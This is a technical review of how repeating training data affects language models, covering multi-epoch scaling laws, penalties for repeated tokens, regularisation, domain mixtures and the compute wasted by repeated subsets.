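In *To Repeat or Not To Repeat*, Xue, Fu and colleagues (2023) trained T5 models, which learn by filling in masked parts of a text, on about 34 billion tokens of C4 per run. Each run made one pass over fresh text, 64 passes over 537 million tokens or 256 passes over 134 million. After 256 passes, the base-size model predicted 61.7% of masked tokens correctly on validation text, compared with 64.6% for the model trained on fresh text. Question answering also got worse, with a score combining precision and recall falling from 90.0 to 88.1.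 Model size affects when this damage appears.

Larger models degraded more. The XL model trained on 134 million tokens used more compute than the smaller Large model trained on 537 million, but did worse. Because those two models differed in both size and amount of text, the researchers also varied the number of parameters while keeping compute per token about the same. Using each layer twice halved the parameters, and the model degraded less. Adding alternative sub-networks, only some of which process any given token, doubled the parameters, and the model degraded more. Raising compute without adding parameters had no clear effect on degradation. The number of parameters therefore seems to matter more than the amount of compute.

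Using cleaner text did not reduce the harm from repetition. When Xue and colleagues repeated Wikipedia, the share of exactly correct answers fell by 3.0 percentage points, compared with 2.5 when they repeated C4. Most standard forms of regularisation also did little. The exception was dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, but it needed retuning for larger models.

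### An additive penalty

Lovelace and colleagues proposed a formula in which repetition can make the loss rise. They count every repeated token as useful training and add a separate cost for overfitting. With their number of extra epochs written as R − 1, the simplest version is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β + P × (R − 1) × N/U

P is the only new constant. The penalty is zero for a single epoch and grows with the number of repeats and the number of parameters per unique token. At first the gain from a larger D outweighs the penalty, but later the penalty grows faster than the gain and the loss rises.

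They fitted the formula to models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters, trained on 50 million to 6 billion unique tokens of FineWeb for 1, 2, 4, 8, 12 or 16 epochs, though not in every combination. They first fitted the basic scaling law to the single-epoch runs, then fitted P to the multi-epoch runs, which gave P = 0.023. The formula explained 95% of the variation in loss among those multi-epoch runs, compared with 58% for the effective-data formula. On the runs that Muennighoff and colleagues had published, it explained 94%, compared with 84% to 87%.

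For a model with 250 million parameters trained for eight epochs on 200 million tokens, the simple formula gives a penalty of 0.023 × 7 × 1.25 = 0.20 nats. A more flexible version with four constants gives 0.135 nats, so the simple formula is only a rough guide to individual runs. In the flexible version, doubling the number of repeats roughly triples the penalty.

A formula that fits past runs well can still lead to poor choices for new ones. The researchers therefore tested three formulas by using each to choose the model size and number of epochs for a given amount of text and compute, then training the models. The basic law treats repeated text as new. The additive law here is the four-constant version.

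| Unique tokens | Compute (operations) | Formula | Parameters | Epochs | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 million | 5 × 10^18 | Basic law | 280 million | 12 | 25.31 |
| | | Effective data | 500 million | 7 | 23.91 |
| | | Additive penalty | 700 million | 5 | 22.90 |
| 500 million | 1 × 10^19 | Basic law | 390 million | 8 | 18.95 |
| | | Effective data | 550 million | 6 | 18.65 |
| | | Additive penalty | 700 million | 5 | 18.48 |
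| 500 million | 2 × 10^19 | Basic law | 700 million | 10 | 20.44 |
| | | Effective data | 950 million | 7 | 19.34 |
| | | Additive penalty | 2.2 billion | 3 | 17.73 |

Using the additive law gave the lowest perplexity each time, because it led to larger models trained for fewer epochs. With 500 million tokens, doubling the compute made the models based on the other two formulas worse.

Muennighoff and colleagues had instead recommended smaller models trained for more epochs. Lovelace and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the constants in the basic law, which the earlier study had taken from other researchers' runs. With those constants, the law explained only 71% of the variation among the earlier study's own single-epoch runs. Refitting them raised this to 99%. With the refitted constants, the effective-data formula also favours larger models and fewer epochs.

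One earlier result conflicts with this. To test their advice, Muennighoff and colleagues trained a model with 27% fewer parameters than the basic law suggested, using 25 billion unique tokens. It reached a lower loss than a model of the suggested size. This run used about 300 times as much compute as the largest models Lovelace and colleagues trained to test their law. The best balance between model size and epochs is therefore less certain for large models than the table suggests.

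### Weight decay and ensembles

Weight decay shrinks every parameter slightly towards zero at each training step, which makes it harder for a model to fit details of particular texts. Its strength, λ, is usually 0.1. Lovelace and colleagues repeated their experiments with stronger weight decay and fitted the constants separately for each strength.

| Weight decay λ | Penalty constant P | Loss floor E (nats) |
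|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0231 | 1.84 |
| 0.5 | 0.0129 | 1.91 |
| 1.0 | 0.0071 | 2.05 |
| 3.0 | 0.0008 | 2.79 |

Raising λ from 0.1 to 1.0 cuts the penalty by about 70%. It also raises the loss in single-epoch training, so strong weight decay helps only when repetition is heavy enough. With 250 million unique tokens, the formula predicts a crossover at about 3 × 10^18 operations, where the two settings produced similar perplexities, 23.38 with λ = 0.1 and 22.93 with λ = 1.0. At about three times the compute, the perplexities were 23.13 and 20.34. The model with strong weight decay trained for six epochs and the other for two, with each number chosen from the fit for that setting.

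By comparison, the choice between two web corpora hardly mattered. P was only 5% lower on FineWeb-Edu, a subset of FineWeb filtered for educational text, than on FineWeb itself. Xue and colleagues also found little effect when they replaced C4 with Wikipedia.

In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) asked how low the loss can go when text is limited and compute is not. They trained models on 200 million tokens of web text. With ordinary settings, adding epochs or parameters eventually raised the loss, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. They then tuned weight decay, learning rate and number of epochs together for each model size. For the two largest models, the best weight decay was 3.2, about 30 times the usual value, and the best number of epochs was 8. With this tuning, the loss fell steadily as models grew, as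 Muennighoff and colleagues had expected. A curve fitted to the losses at the four model sizes levels off at 3.43 nats.

An ensemble reduced the loss further. Kim and colleagues trained several 300-million-parameter models on the same text, with different random starting values and data orders, and averaged their predictions on a logarithmic scale. An ensemble of three had a lower loss than the 3.43 nats predicted for a single model of unlimited size. A curve fitted to the losses of ensembles of up to five models levels off at 3.34 nats, or 3.27 when each model trains for more epochs with less weight decay. The researchers suggest that slightly overfitted models may complement one another by learning different features of the text.

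Using both larger models and larger ensembles would reach the same loss with an estimated 5.17 times less text than ordinary settings need. That figure compares extrapolated limits, not trained models. More practically, a single 300-million-parameter model trained to imitate an ensemble of eight kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement. The number of useful passes over a text therefore depends strongly on the training method.

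### The value of a repeated token

The formulas so far infer the value of repeated text from a fit to many runs. Chai and Xiong measured it more directly. For each model size, they trained a series of models for one epoch on different amounts of text, which gave a curve of loss against fresh tokens. They then looked up how many fresh tokens would give the same loss as a repeated run, a number they call U_eq. The average value of a repeated token is

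η = (U_eq − U)/(D − U)

An η of 1 means that repeated text is as good as fresh text, and 0 means that it adds nothing. For example, a 59-million-parameter model trained for two epochs on 25 billion tokens reached the same loss as one trained for a single epoch on 46.2 billion. The second pass was therefore worth 21.2 billion fresh tokens, so η = 21.2/25 = 0.85. The loss curve is so flat here that an error of 0.002 bpb in the repeated run's loss could put η as low as 0.63 or as high as 1.12.

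Their main experiment used five model sizes from 23 million to 361 million parameters, 5 to 300 training tokens per parameter, and 1 to 16 epochs. All the text came from the Common Crawl part of SlimPajama, a deduplicated collection. A token in the second epoch was worth 0.87 to 1.02 fresh tokens on average, depending on the training budget. Later epochs lost value faster in short runs than in long ones. With 5 tokens per parameter, η fell from about 0.9 at two epochs to zero or below at eight. With 300 tokens per parameter, it fell only to 0.65.

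Excess loss followed a simple rule across the whole experiment:

excess loss = 0.0203 × z^1.07 bpb, where z = (R − 1) × N/U

Here N includes the embedding parameters, which represent the vocabulary. The same z appears in the additive penalty, and the exponent is close to 1, so two groups using different corpora and training methods arrived at similar rules. Chai and Xiong fitted their rule to the 113 repeated runs, out of 140, whose excess loss was distinguishable from chance variation.

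A model trained for four epochs with D/N = 20, roughly the ratio that Hoffmann and colleagues used for Chinchilla, has U/N = 20/4 = 5 unique tokens per parameter, so z = 3/5 = 0.6. The excess loss is 0.0203 × 0.6^1.07 = 0.012 bpb. At four bytes per token, this is about 0.03 nats per token, or 3% in perplexity. The simple additive formula gives 0.023 × 0.6 = 0.014 nats for the same case. Muennighoff and colleagues trained an 8.7-billion-parameter model, also with about 20 tokens per parameter, which had an excess loss of roughly 0.01 nats. All three estimates support the claim that four epochs at this budget are nearly as good as fresh text.

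The estimates diverge for longer runs. Chai and Xiong define a critical number of epochs, at which repeated tokens are worth half as much as fresh ones on average, and found that it is approximately

R_c = 2.7 × (D/N)^0.24

This gives 5.5 epochs at 20 tokens per parameter and 10.6 at 300, and the result hardly depends on model size. The measured values at 20 tokens per parameter and below were slightly lower, at 4.0 to 5.3. The effective-data formula with R* = 15.39 reaches half value only at about 25 epochs. Part of the gap is probably because that fit excluded runs with rising loss. Chai and Xiong also trained without weight decay or dropout, which makes repetition more harmful, so their critical numbers may be too low for a well-regularised model.

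The critical number rises with the training budget because fresh text also becomes less valuable. In a long run, another fresh token lowers the loss very little. The harm from a repeat falls even faster as unique text per parameter increases, so the repeat keeps more of its value relative to fresh text.

According to Chai and Xiong, Qin and colleagues (2026) found the opposite trend, estimating from a fitted law that repeated tokens lose value as tokens per parameter increase. When Chai and Xiong derived the values from a fitted law themselves, they found no consistent trend, which suggests that the method accounts for some of the disagreement. But Qin and colleagues also tuned weight decay for each run, which may also contribute, and nobody has yet tested the two explanations separately.

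### What each study holds fixed

Advice about model size seems to conflict because researchers hold different quantities fixed as they move to larger models. The formula for z shows what to expect in each case.

If U is fixed, z grows in proportion to N. A model with four times as many parameters has four times the z at the same number of epochs, and about 4.4 times the predicted excess loss. Larger models should therefore reach their lowest loss sooner. Chai and Xiong tested this by training eight model sizes on the same 1 billion tokens. The three smallest, with 14 to 59 million parameters, showed no clear rise in loss even after 64 epochs. The other five did:

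| Parameters | Best number of epochs | Change in bpb from 1 epoch to 32 |
|---|---|---|
| 127 million | 15.3 | −0.087 |
| 252 million | 7.9 | −0.056 |
| 511 million | 5.8 | −0.009 |
| 1 billion | 4.1 | +0.191 |
| 2 billion | 3.6 | +0.496 |

The fractional values come from curves drawn through the runs with the lowest losses. A second epoch still helped every model, and helped the large ones more than the small ones.

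If unique text grows in proportion to model size, so that U/N stays fixed, z hardly changes. With 2.5 unique tokens per parameter, the best number of epochs on Common Crawl text stayed between 3.7 and 4.4 for models from 23 million to 1.2 billion parameters. If D/N is fixed, as in a further set of runs that repeated only part of the text, repetition harms larger models slightly less, because embeddings make up a smaller share of their parameters.

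These cases explain much of the earlier disagreement. Xue and colleagues gave every model size the same subsets, so larger models had a higher z and degraded more. The four-epoch result came from models with about 20 training tokens per parameter, where z is only 0.6. Large models tolerate less repetition when the corpus is fixed, but not necessarily when it grows with the model.

Wang and Kanamori (2026), in *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining*, found the same pattern in a more common situation, where a scarce specialist corpus supplies 80% of the training text and general web pages supply the rest. They fixed the specialist corpus at 100 million tokens. For a model with 520 million parameters, eight passes over mathematical and scientific text gave a loss 0.52 nats lower than sixteen passes, with half the training tokens. Using the number of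 passes that was best for an 80-million-parameter model would have raised the larger model's loss by 0.85 nats on medical papers and 2.49 nats on court decisions. They therefore use trends across several small models to pick three candidate repetition counts for the large one.

The choice between a larger model and more epochs also depends on the range of the experiments. Under Chai and Xiong's formula, model size and epochs increase together as compute grows on a fixed corpus, until the loss stops falling near the critical number of epochs. For 500 million unique tokens, that point is at 164 million parameters and 5.3 epochs. But without stronger weight decay, the additive-penalty experiments reached their lowest perplexity on the same number of tokens with 2.2 billion parameters and three epochs. That model had fewer than one training token per parameter, whereas Chai and Xiong's formula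 covers only models with at least five. They acknowledge that further gains could lie outside this range.

### Order, source and tokenization

Two runs with the same N, U and R can end with different losses. Chai and Xiong divided 1 billion tokens into shards and trained models of 59 to 511 million parameters on them in three ways. The first was the usual method of making one full pass over the corpus after another. The second reordered the shards in each epoch, which changed the loss by less than 0.01 bpb. The third repeated each shard several times in a row before moving to the next, which raised held-out loss by up to 0.46 bpb.

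Consecutive repetition also nearly removed the gap between loss on unseen text and loss on training text. For the 511-million-parameter model with eight repeats, the gap shrank from 0.10 to 0.005 bpb. The model was worse despite this smaller gap, which developers often read as a sign of good generalisation. The gap probably shrank because the model had forgotten the early shards by the end of training, so it predicted seen text almost as badly as new text.

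The effect of repetition also depends on the kind of text. Chai and Xiong trained a 59-million-parameter model separately on each of seven sources, using 200 million unique tokens per source. On every source, the model kept improving for at least four epochs. By 16 epochs, the loss on program code from GitHub had risen 0.16 bpb above its lowest point, while the loss on books had not risen.

The rise was larger for sources with lower unigram entropy, which is the average unpredictability of a token given only overall token frequencies (correlation −0.89). Code has low entropy because it uses a few tokens very often. Seven sources are a small sample, and they differ in many other ways, but a measure based on file compression ranked them in the same order. The earlier finding that quality made little difference came from comparing C4 with Wikipedia and two versions of FineWeb, all mainly prose.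 Code seems to tolerate fewer repeats than prose, while filtering prose for quality makes little difference.

Developers can also vary how repeated text is split into tokens. The usual tokenizer starts from single bytes and merges frequent neighbours into longer tokens by fixed rules. BPE-dropout randomly skips some of these merges, so a word may be one token in the first epoch and three in the next. Chai and Xiong trained 45-million-parameter models with 5% of merges skipped and always scored them with the normal tokenizer.

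| Epochs | Change in bpb with BPE-dropout |
|---|---|
| 1 | +0.021 |
| 4 | +0.010 |
| 8 | −0.022 |
| 16 | −0.154 |

The method hurts when text is fresh or lightly repeated, because the model trains on unusual splits that do not appear in the test. With heavy repetition, the benefit of varied splits outweighs the harm from this mismatch. The method reduced the rise in loss between 4 and 16 epochs from 0.218 to 0.054 bpb. Splitting words more finely also produces up to 5% more tokens from the same text, so the compared runs do not use exactly equal compute. Switching the method off for the last fifth of training helped slightly in runs of up to four epochs but hurt at 16.

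### Diffusion language models

Ordinary language models are autoregressive, meaning they predict each token from those before it. Masked diffusion language models instead learn to restore tokens hidden at random throughout a text. Because the hidden tokens change with each pass, repeating a document gives the model a different prediction task.

*Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) compares diffusion and autoregressive models trained over many epochs. The diffusion models gained more from repeated text and overtook the autoregressive models once training exceeded a certain amount of compute. Diffusion models are therefore an option when text is scarce and compute is plentiful.

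*What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) attributes most of the advantage to the random hiding of tokens rather than to diffusion itself. It reports that autoregressive models with dropout and weight decay can do as well or better, which fits the results for weight decay and BPE-dropout above. But hiding tokens does not prevent overfitting by itself, since the T5 models that Xue and colleagues trained also learned from masked text and still got worse after 256 passes.

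### Fine-tuning on long reasoning traces

All the results so far concern pretraining, in which a model learns from general text. Developers often then fine-tune the model on a much smaller set of examples. For reasoning models, these are step-by-step solutions written by another model, sometimes thousands of tokens long. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) reported that repeating examples many times during fine-tuning works better than using fresh ones for the same number of training steps.

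They fine-tuned three pretrained models on between 200 and 51,200 examples. In each comparison, the number of examples times the number of epochs was constant. The table shows average accuracy on two sets of competition mathematics problems and one set of graduate-level science questions, after 51,200 training steps.

| Epochs | Different examples | Olmo3-7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
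| 1 | 51,200 | 17.2% | 15.0% | 8.4% |
| 8 | 6,400 | 36.5% | 33.4% | 29.1% |
| 16 | 3,200 | 38.5% | 37.6% | 25.7% |
| 128 | 400 | 38.4% | 30.4% | 12.4% |

Accuracy improved until the models could predict nearly every token of the training examples, then levelled off or fell. The smallest model memorised its examples soonest, and its accuracy also declined soonest. Kopiczko and colleagues suggest using accuracy on training tokens to decide when to stop. Repetition helped even when the solutions in the examples ended in wrong answers.

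The researchers cannot fully explain the gain, but part of it came from the model learning to finish its solutions within the 30,000-token limit. Olmo3-7B finished only 24% of them after one epoch, compared with 89% after 32, and an unfinished solution cannot score. The model may already have had much of the necessary knowledge from pretraining and needed repeated examples mainly to learn the form of a complete solution.

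The result is compatible with the pretraining studies because it is based on a different measure. Loss on held-out reasoning examples kept rising while accuracy on the problems improved, so a developer who chose the number of epochs by held-out perplexity would have stopped too early.

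## Repeating a small part of a corpus many times

Most of the text in a cleaned web corpus is not repeated, but a small part occurs many times. In the cleaned corpus that Wang and colleagues examined, lines that occurred more than 20 times still made up 11% of the text. To imitate this, researchers take most of the training tokens from fresh text and the rest from a small pool of documents that the model sees R times. If the model trains on D tokens and a fraction f of them come from the pool, the pool contains f × D/R distinct tokens, so for a fixed f, a higher repeat count means a smaller pool.

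The held-out set contains none of the repeated text, so a model with a higher loss on this set than one trained on the same number of fresh tokens generalises worse. Researchers pick the repeated text at random, so it matches the fresh text in topics and quality, unlike the duplicates left in real corpora, such as menus and licences.

### A harmful middle range

Hernandez and colleagues ran the first large experiment of this kind in 2022. They trained models of up to about 1 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, mostly filtered web pages and books. They varied the fraction of training data that was repeated, up to 90%, and for each fraction they varied the number of repeats.

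Repetition did the most harm at intermediate repeat counts. With repeated data making up 10% of training tokens, the test loss of a model with 800 million parameters was highest when 0.1% of the data appeared about 100 times. This was nearly as high as the loss of a model with 340 million parameters trained on fresh text. Repeating a larger portion a few times, or a tiny portion many thousands of times, did much less harm.

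Hernandez and colleagues give losses of roughly 2.0 nats for an 800-million-parameter model and 2.2 nats for a model half that size. Under the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues, the difference is only 0.10 nats. By these estimates, halving the effective model size raises perplexity by 11% to 22%.

The worst case became much more severe as the repeated fraction grew:

| Repeated fraction f | Largest reported reduction in effective model size |
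|---|---|
| 3% | 1.15 times |
| 10% | About 2 times |
| 50% | 50 times, for a model with 1.5 million parameters (10 times for one with 800 million) |
| 90% | 73 times |

The harmful repeat count also depends on model size. With 122 repeats and f = 10%, models below about 100 million parameters followed the normal scaling law almost exactly, but larger ones performed clearly worse than it predicts. With 1,220 repeats, the damage was greatest between 10 and 100 million parameters, where models performed like ones 0.55 times their size. At 1 billion parameters, the ratio was 0.8. A developer who tests a corpus only on small models could therefore miss a problem that appears in the full-sized model.

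For each model size, the researchers estimated the range of repeat counts that caused at least half of the maximum damage. Power laws fitted both ends of the range:

- lower end: R = 4.2 × 10^6 × N^(−0.56)
- upper end: R = 5.1 × 10^7 × N^(−0.50)

For a model with 800 million parameters, the range runs from about 43 to 1,800 repeats. For one with 175 billion, the size of GPT-3, it would start at about 2. That estimate extrapolates to a model more than 100 times larger than any tested, and assumes training on only 100 billion tokens, far fewer than developers now use. The fits were also noisy. Hernandez and colleagues found a clear trend only by averaging over repeated fractions from 3% to 90%, and they excluded the 1% runs because those varied too much.

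Further training on other text reduced the damage but did not remove it. The researchers took models from the most harmful setting and fine-tuned them on Python code with no deliberate repeats. The models soon forgot most of the repeated text, but they still performed like models 1.6 times smaller trained on Python from scratch. This lasting deficit required extreme repetition in pretraining (f = 90%).

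### Double descent during training

In the 800-million-parameter models with f = 90%, test loss fell at first, rose in the middle of training and then fell again for pools seen between 100 and 10,000 times. Other researchers had already found this pattern, called double descent, in decision trees and small neural networks. With f = 50%, test loss barely improved for a long stretch of training instead of rising.

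Hernandez and colleagues attribute the harmful middle range to this curve. Every run ends after the same number of tokens. By then, a model that sees a large pool only a few times has not memorised it, while one that sees a tiny pool thousands of times has memorised it early enough for its test loss to recover. With a pool of intermediate size, training can end while the damage is still near its worst.

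The peaks and plateaus occurred as training loss on the repeated text approached zero. Developers can watch for this warning sign by recording the loss on suspected duplicates separately from the loss on other training text. The problem may not show in the average training loss, because falling loss on the repeated text offsets slower progress on everything else.

The same models lost much of their ability to copy text from earlier in a passage. This is a clue to what changed inside them, which cannot be determined from the loss measurements alone.

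### Repetition in compute-optimal runs

All these models trained on 100 billion tokens, so the 800-million-parameter model had 125 tokens per parameter, while a model with 1.5 million parameters had about 67,000. In *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with training budgets that grew with model size.

They trained models of six sizes, from 34 to 344 million parameters, on a deduplicated version of FineWeb-Edu. The standard budget was 20 tokens per parameter, but they also trained all but the largest model on other budgets, from 5 to as many as 80. They kept f at 10% and varied R from 1 to 20,000. They set aside about 150 million tokens for evaluation before choosing any pool, and they shuffled the copies among the fresh documents.

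In all 25 combinations of model size and budget, loss was highest at an intermediate repeat count. The peak was 1.0% to 4.2% above the loss of the matching run on fresh text, with a median of 3.1%. At the highest repeat counts, loss was usually still above that baseline.

To locate each peak more precisely than the tested values of R allowed, the researchers fitted a bell curve to the loss as a function of log R. The worst repeat count fell as models grew:

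| | 34 million parameters | 344 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Training tokens (20 per parameter) | 680 million | 6.9 billion |
| Tokens spent on repeated text | 68 million | 690 million |
| Most harmful repeat count | About 1,400 | About 155 |
| Distinct tokens in that pool | About 50,000 | About 4.5 million |
| Pool as a share of the training budget | 0.007% | 0.065% |

Training for longer or shorter than 20 tokens per parameter hardly moved the peak. Across all the runs, the fit was

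R_peak = 2.31 × 10^10 × N^(−0.96)

so a model with ten times as many parameters is most vulnerable at about a ninth of the repeat count.

These peaks lie inside the harmful ranges from the 2022 experiment, which are roughly 250 to 8,700 repeats for 34 million parameters and 70 to 2,700 for 344 million. But an exponent of −0.96 is much steeper than −0.50 or −0.56. Part of the difference may come from how the researchers counted parameters. Chudnovsky and colleagues included the embeddings, which make up 85% of their smallest model and about half of their largest. Without embeddings, their models span a 34-fold range of sizes instead of a tenfold one, and the same two peaks give an exponent of about −0.62. If the earlier counts left embeddings out, the two sets of experiments agree fairly well.

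At 7 billion parameters, the newer formula puts the worst repeat count at about 8, whereas the older one gives a harmful range of 13 to 610. At about 60 billion, the newer formula gives R = 1, which means no repetition, and Chudnovsky and colleagues acknowledge that the formula cannot hold for very large models. Both formulas are more useful for showing that the harmful repeat count falls with model size than for predicting its value in a frontier model.

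Their abstract states that the most damaging amount of repeated data grows faster than compute, but their own fit does not quite support this. In the fit, the size of the most harmful pool is proportional to C^0.93, where C is the training compute, so ten times the compute makes the pool 8.5 times as large. The pool does grow faster than the training set, which becomes only about 3.2 times as large at a fixed number of tokens per parameter. The corresponding sentence in the conference abstract of *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* mentions only a power law in model size.

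### From loss to wasted compute

An increase of 3% in loss sounds small. To judge its practical importance, Chudnovsky and colleagues calculated how much compute a run without repetition would need to reach the same loss. They fitted a curve to their six runs on fresh text at 20 tokens per parameter:

L = 2.365 + 6.647 × 10^5 × C^(−0.317)

Here C is the number of arithmetic operations, approximately 6 × N × D. For the 344-million-parameter model, a loss increase of 3% converts to compute as follows:

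1. The run uses C = 6 × 344 million × 6.88 billion = 1.42 × 10^19 operations.
2. The curve gives a loss of 2.365 + 0.564 = 2.929 nats on fresh text.
3. A 3% increase adds 0.088 nats, so the part of the loss above the floor of 2.365 rises from 0.564 to 0.652.
4. A run on fresh text would reach that loss with (0.564/0.652)^(1/0.317) = 0.63 of the compute.

The compute-equivalent loss is therefore 37%, or 34% for an increase of 2.7%. Chudnovsky and colleagues report 33% for this model at its worst repeat count.

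The pool supplied only 10% of the training tokens, but repeating it did much more harm than wasting those tokens would have done. The scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues predicts that leaving out a tenth of the training tokens would raise the loss by only about 0.02 nats, roughly a quarter of the increase in the example. At the worst repeat count, the model would probably have performed better without the pool.

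The reported compute-equivalent loss grows with model size:

| Parameters | Compute-equivalent loss at the worst repeat count |
|---|---|
| 34 million | 19% |
| 48 million | 19% |
| 63 million | 21% |
| 93 million | 21% |
| 153 million | 26% |
| 344 million | 33% |

Repetition nevertheless raised the larger model's loss by less. Converted back to loss using the curve, 19% at 34 million parameters corresponds to an increase of about 0.17 nats, or 3.5%, while 33% at 344 million parameters corresponds to about 0.08 nats, or 2.6%. The larger model wastes a greater share of its compute because its loss is closer to the lower limit, where each further improvement takes more compute.

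The exact percentages are uncertain. The curve has three constants fitted to only six runs, which Chudnovsky and colleagues describe as barely enough. It matches those runs to within about 0.015 nats, and an error of that size would move the largest model's figure from 33% to anywhere between about 28% and 38%. The team also trained only one model per setting, so they could not measure how much the loss varies by chance.

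They write that the figures for the smaller models are less certain because those models are closer to the loss floor. On their curve, however, the 34-million-parameter model is 2.4 nats above the floor and the 344-million-parameter model is only 0.56 nats above it. The headline figure is therefore the most sensitive to the value of the floor.

Even so, the main conclusion does not depend on the floor. The compute needed to match the damaged 344-million-parameter model lies between the amounts used to train the two largest models on fresh text. Interpolating linearly between the curve's values for those two models, with compute on a logarithmic scale, gives a waste of about 28%. The researchers also report that the 33% figure changes little when they refit the curve without one of the six runs.

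### Moderate repeat counts

In both experiments, the peak came at more than 100 repeats for models of a few hundred million parameters. Developers who deliberately repeat text usually repeat it far fewer times. Chai and Xiong tested this lower range alongside their work on whole corpora, using subsets that appeared up to 32 times in training.

In their main test, they trained 45-million-parameter models on 805 million tokens of web pages, code or books. They tried nine combinations of f and R on each source, with three runs per combination. Every combination gave a higher loss than fresh text on every source, and for a given f the loss rose with R.

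They summarise the results in a formula:

excess loss ∝ f^1.63 × z_sub^0.53, where z_sub = (R − 1) × N × R/(f × D)

Here z_sub is the number of extra passes divided by the distinct pool tokens per parameter, and N includes embeddings. The exponent of 1.63 applies only if z_sub stays the same, and z_sub itself depends on f. Multiplying out gives

excess loss ∝ f^1.10 × [R × (R − 1)]^0.53 × (N/D)^0.53

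Doubling the repeated fraction f at the same repeat count R therefore slightly more than doubles the harm. When R is large, doubling R has almost the same effect, so the harm is roughly proportional to f × R.

Chai and Xiong found a similar pattern in a separate series of single runs. They looked for the highest repeat count (R) that kept the excess loss within 0.01 bpb, or about 3% in perplexity at four bytes per token. On web text, this limit was about 2.7 × f^(−0.87), where f is the fraction of training made up of repeated text. That allows about 20 repeats if f is 10% and about 5 if it is half. The rule is approximate, since f × R at the limit ranged from 1.65 to 4.07 across model sizes and repeated fractions.

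They also tested larger models, always training on 20 tokens per parameter and drawing half of those tokens from repeated text. The table gives the excess loss in bits per byte.

| Parameters | Web text, R = 2 | Code, R = 2 | Web text, R = 8 | Code, R = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 million | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.032 | 0.034 |
| 185 million | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.025 | 0.030 |
| 361 million | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.025 | 0.027 |
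| 792 million | 0.002 | 0.003 | 0.022 | 0.027 |
| 1.2 billion | 0.002 | 0.003 | 0.022 | 0.027 |

Seeing half of the text twice raised loss by at most about 0.004 bpb, or roughly 1% in perplexity. Seeing it eight times raised perplexity by 6% to 10%. The increase was somewhat smaller for larger models, in line with the smaller share of embeddings among their parameters. Training for longer relative to model size also helps, as the increase from eight repeats was about twice as large with 4.5 tokens per parameter as with 20.

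Repeats do more harm when they are concentrated on less text. Chai and Xiong compared 18 pairs of runs. In each pair, one run drew half of its training tokens from a pool it saw twice, and the other drew a third from a pool it saw four times. Both trained on the same number of tokens, 75% of them distinct. The more concentrated run had the higher loss in every pair, though the average difference was small, at 0.0039 bpb.

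This excess loss builds up during training, so comparing unfinished runs can give the wrong ranking. Halfway through, showing half of the text 32 times gave an excess loss of 0.116 bpb, compared with 0.068 for showing all of it eight times. The order reversed in the last tenth of training, while the learning rate was falling, and the final excess losses were about 0.14 bpb for the first and 0.169 for the second.

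The finding that harm rises with R here is consistent with the intermediate peak, because these runs stop well before it. The formula does not hold for hundreds of repeats, where the harm eventually falls again.

### Repeating one scarce domain

Developers often deliberately repeat a small part of a corpus because they have little text in a particular language or subject. They mix this text with plentiful general text to minimise loss on the scarce domain. Recent work on such mixtures recommends more repetition than the experiments above seem to support.

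Sedova, Seto and colleagues trained more than 2,000 models with 101 to 805 million parameters for *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026). In one set of runs, the scarce text was 50 million to 1 billion tokens of German, mixed with as much English as needed. In others, it was French, Swahili, mathematics or the highest-rated part of a web corpus. Loss on the scarce domain was often lowest after 15 to 20 repeats, well above the four epochs that developers commonly treat as a limit.

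The share of German in the training data needed to reach the best repeat count depended on the length of training. With 50 million German tokens, it was 9.5% for the 101-million-parameter model and 1.9% for a 539-million-parameter model. The models trained on about 100 tokens per parameter, so both shares amount to about 20 repeats over a full run.

These results are consistent with the earlier ones because the comparisons were different. Chai and Xiong compared repeated text with fresh text of the same kind, whereas Sedova and colleagues had no more German text, so they compared repeating it with adding more English. A model can learn more about German from a repeated German document than from a new English one, even if it would have learned still more from a new German document. Sedova and colleagues also judged the mixtures by loss on the scarce domain, so their best repeat counts don't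 account for any decline in English performance.

They suggest that the English text acts as regularisation. Their scaling law reflects this by giving each extra pass over the scarce text less value while counting every general token in full. Mixtures chosen with the law wasted a median of 26% of training tokens compared with the best mixture in hindsight, and at least 76% in the worst tenth of cases. The median waste was 88% with a formula that treated repeated tokens as new.

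If the boundary of the domain is flexible, adding slightly worse text can be better than repeating the best text. In the experiment on web quality, a model that repeated the top 1% of documents (26 million tokens) reached a loss of 2.80 nats after 30 billion training tokens, while a model that used a broader selection from the top 10% reached 2.33.

In *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2026) found lower optimal repetition counts. They mixed web text with mathematics, code, Wikipedia or medical text, and used more than 100 training tokens per parameter at every model size. The distinct domain text made up 2.5%, 5% or 10% of the training budget, and they trained on it one to seven times.

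| Domain | Repeat count with the lowest loss on that domain |
|---|---|
| Mathematics | 5 to 6 |
| Code | 4 to 5 |
| Wikipedia | 3 to 4 |
| Medical text | 3 to 4 |

The best number of repeats barely changed with the amount of distinct text. Relative to the training budget, these pools were much larger than the 50 million tokens of German, so each extra pass displaced far more web text. Seven passes over a pool equal to 10% of the training budget fill 70% of the run. That may explain part of the gap between 3 to 6 repeats and 15 to 20, though the domains and training settings also differed.

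As models grew, the best repeat count fell in Sedova and colleagues' experiments but rose slightly in Li and colleagues'. The difference again comes from what the researchers held fixed, since Sedova and colleagues kept the German corpus the same size for every model, while Li and colleagues used more domain text for larger models. Li and colleagues conclude that a repeat count that is safe for a small model should also be safe for a larger one with the same number of tokens per parameter.

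It is less clear how well different kinds of text tolerate repetition. Li and colleagues found that domains with a lower loss had a higher best repeat count, with a correlation of −0.94, but they tested only four domains, each in several settings. Chai and Xiong, however, found that code, the most predictable of their sources, tolerated fewer epochs than web text when the whole corpus was from one source. No experiment has yet tested the same domains both alone and in a mixture.

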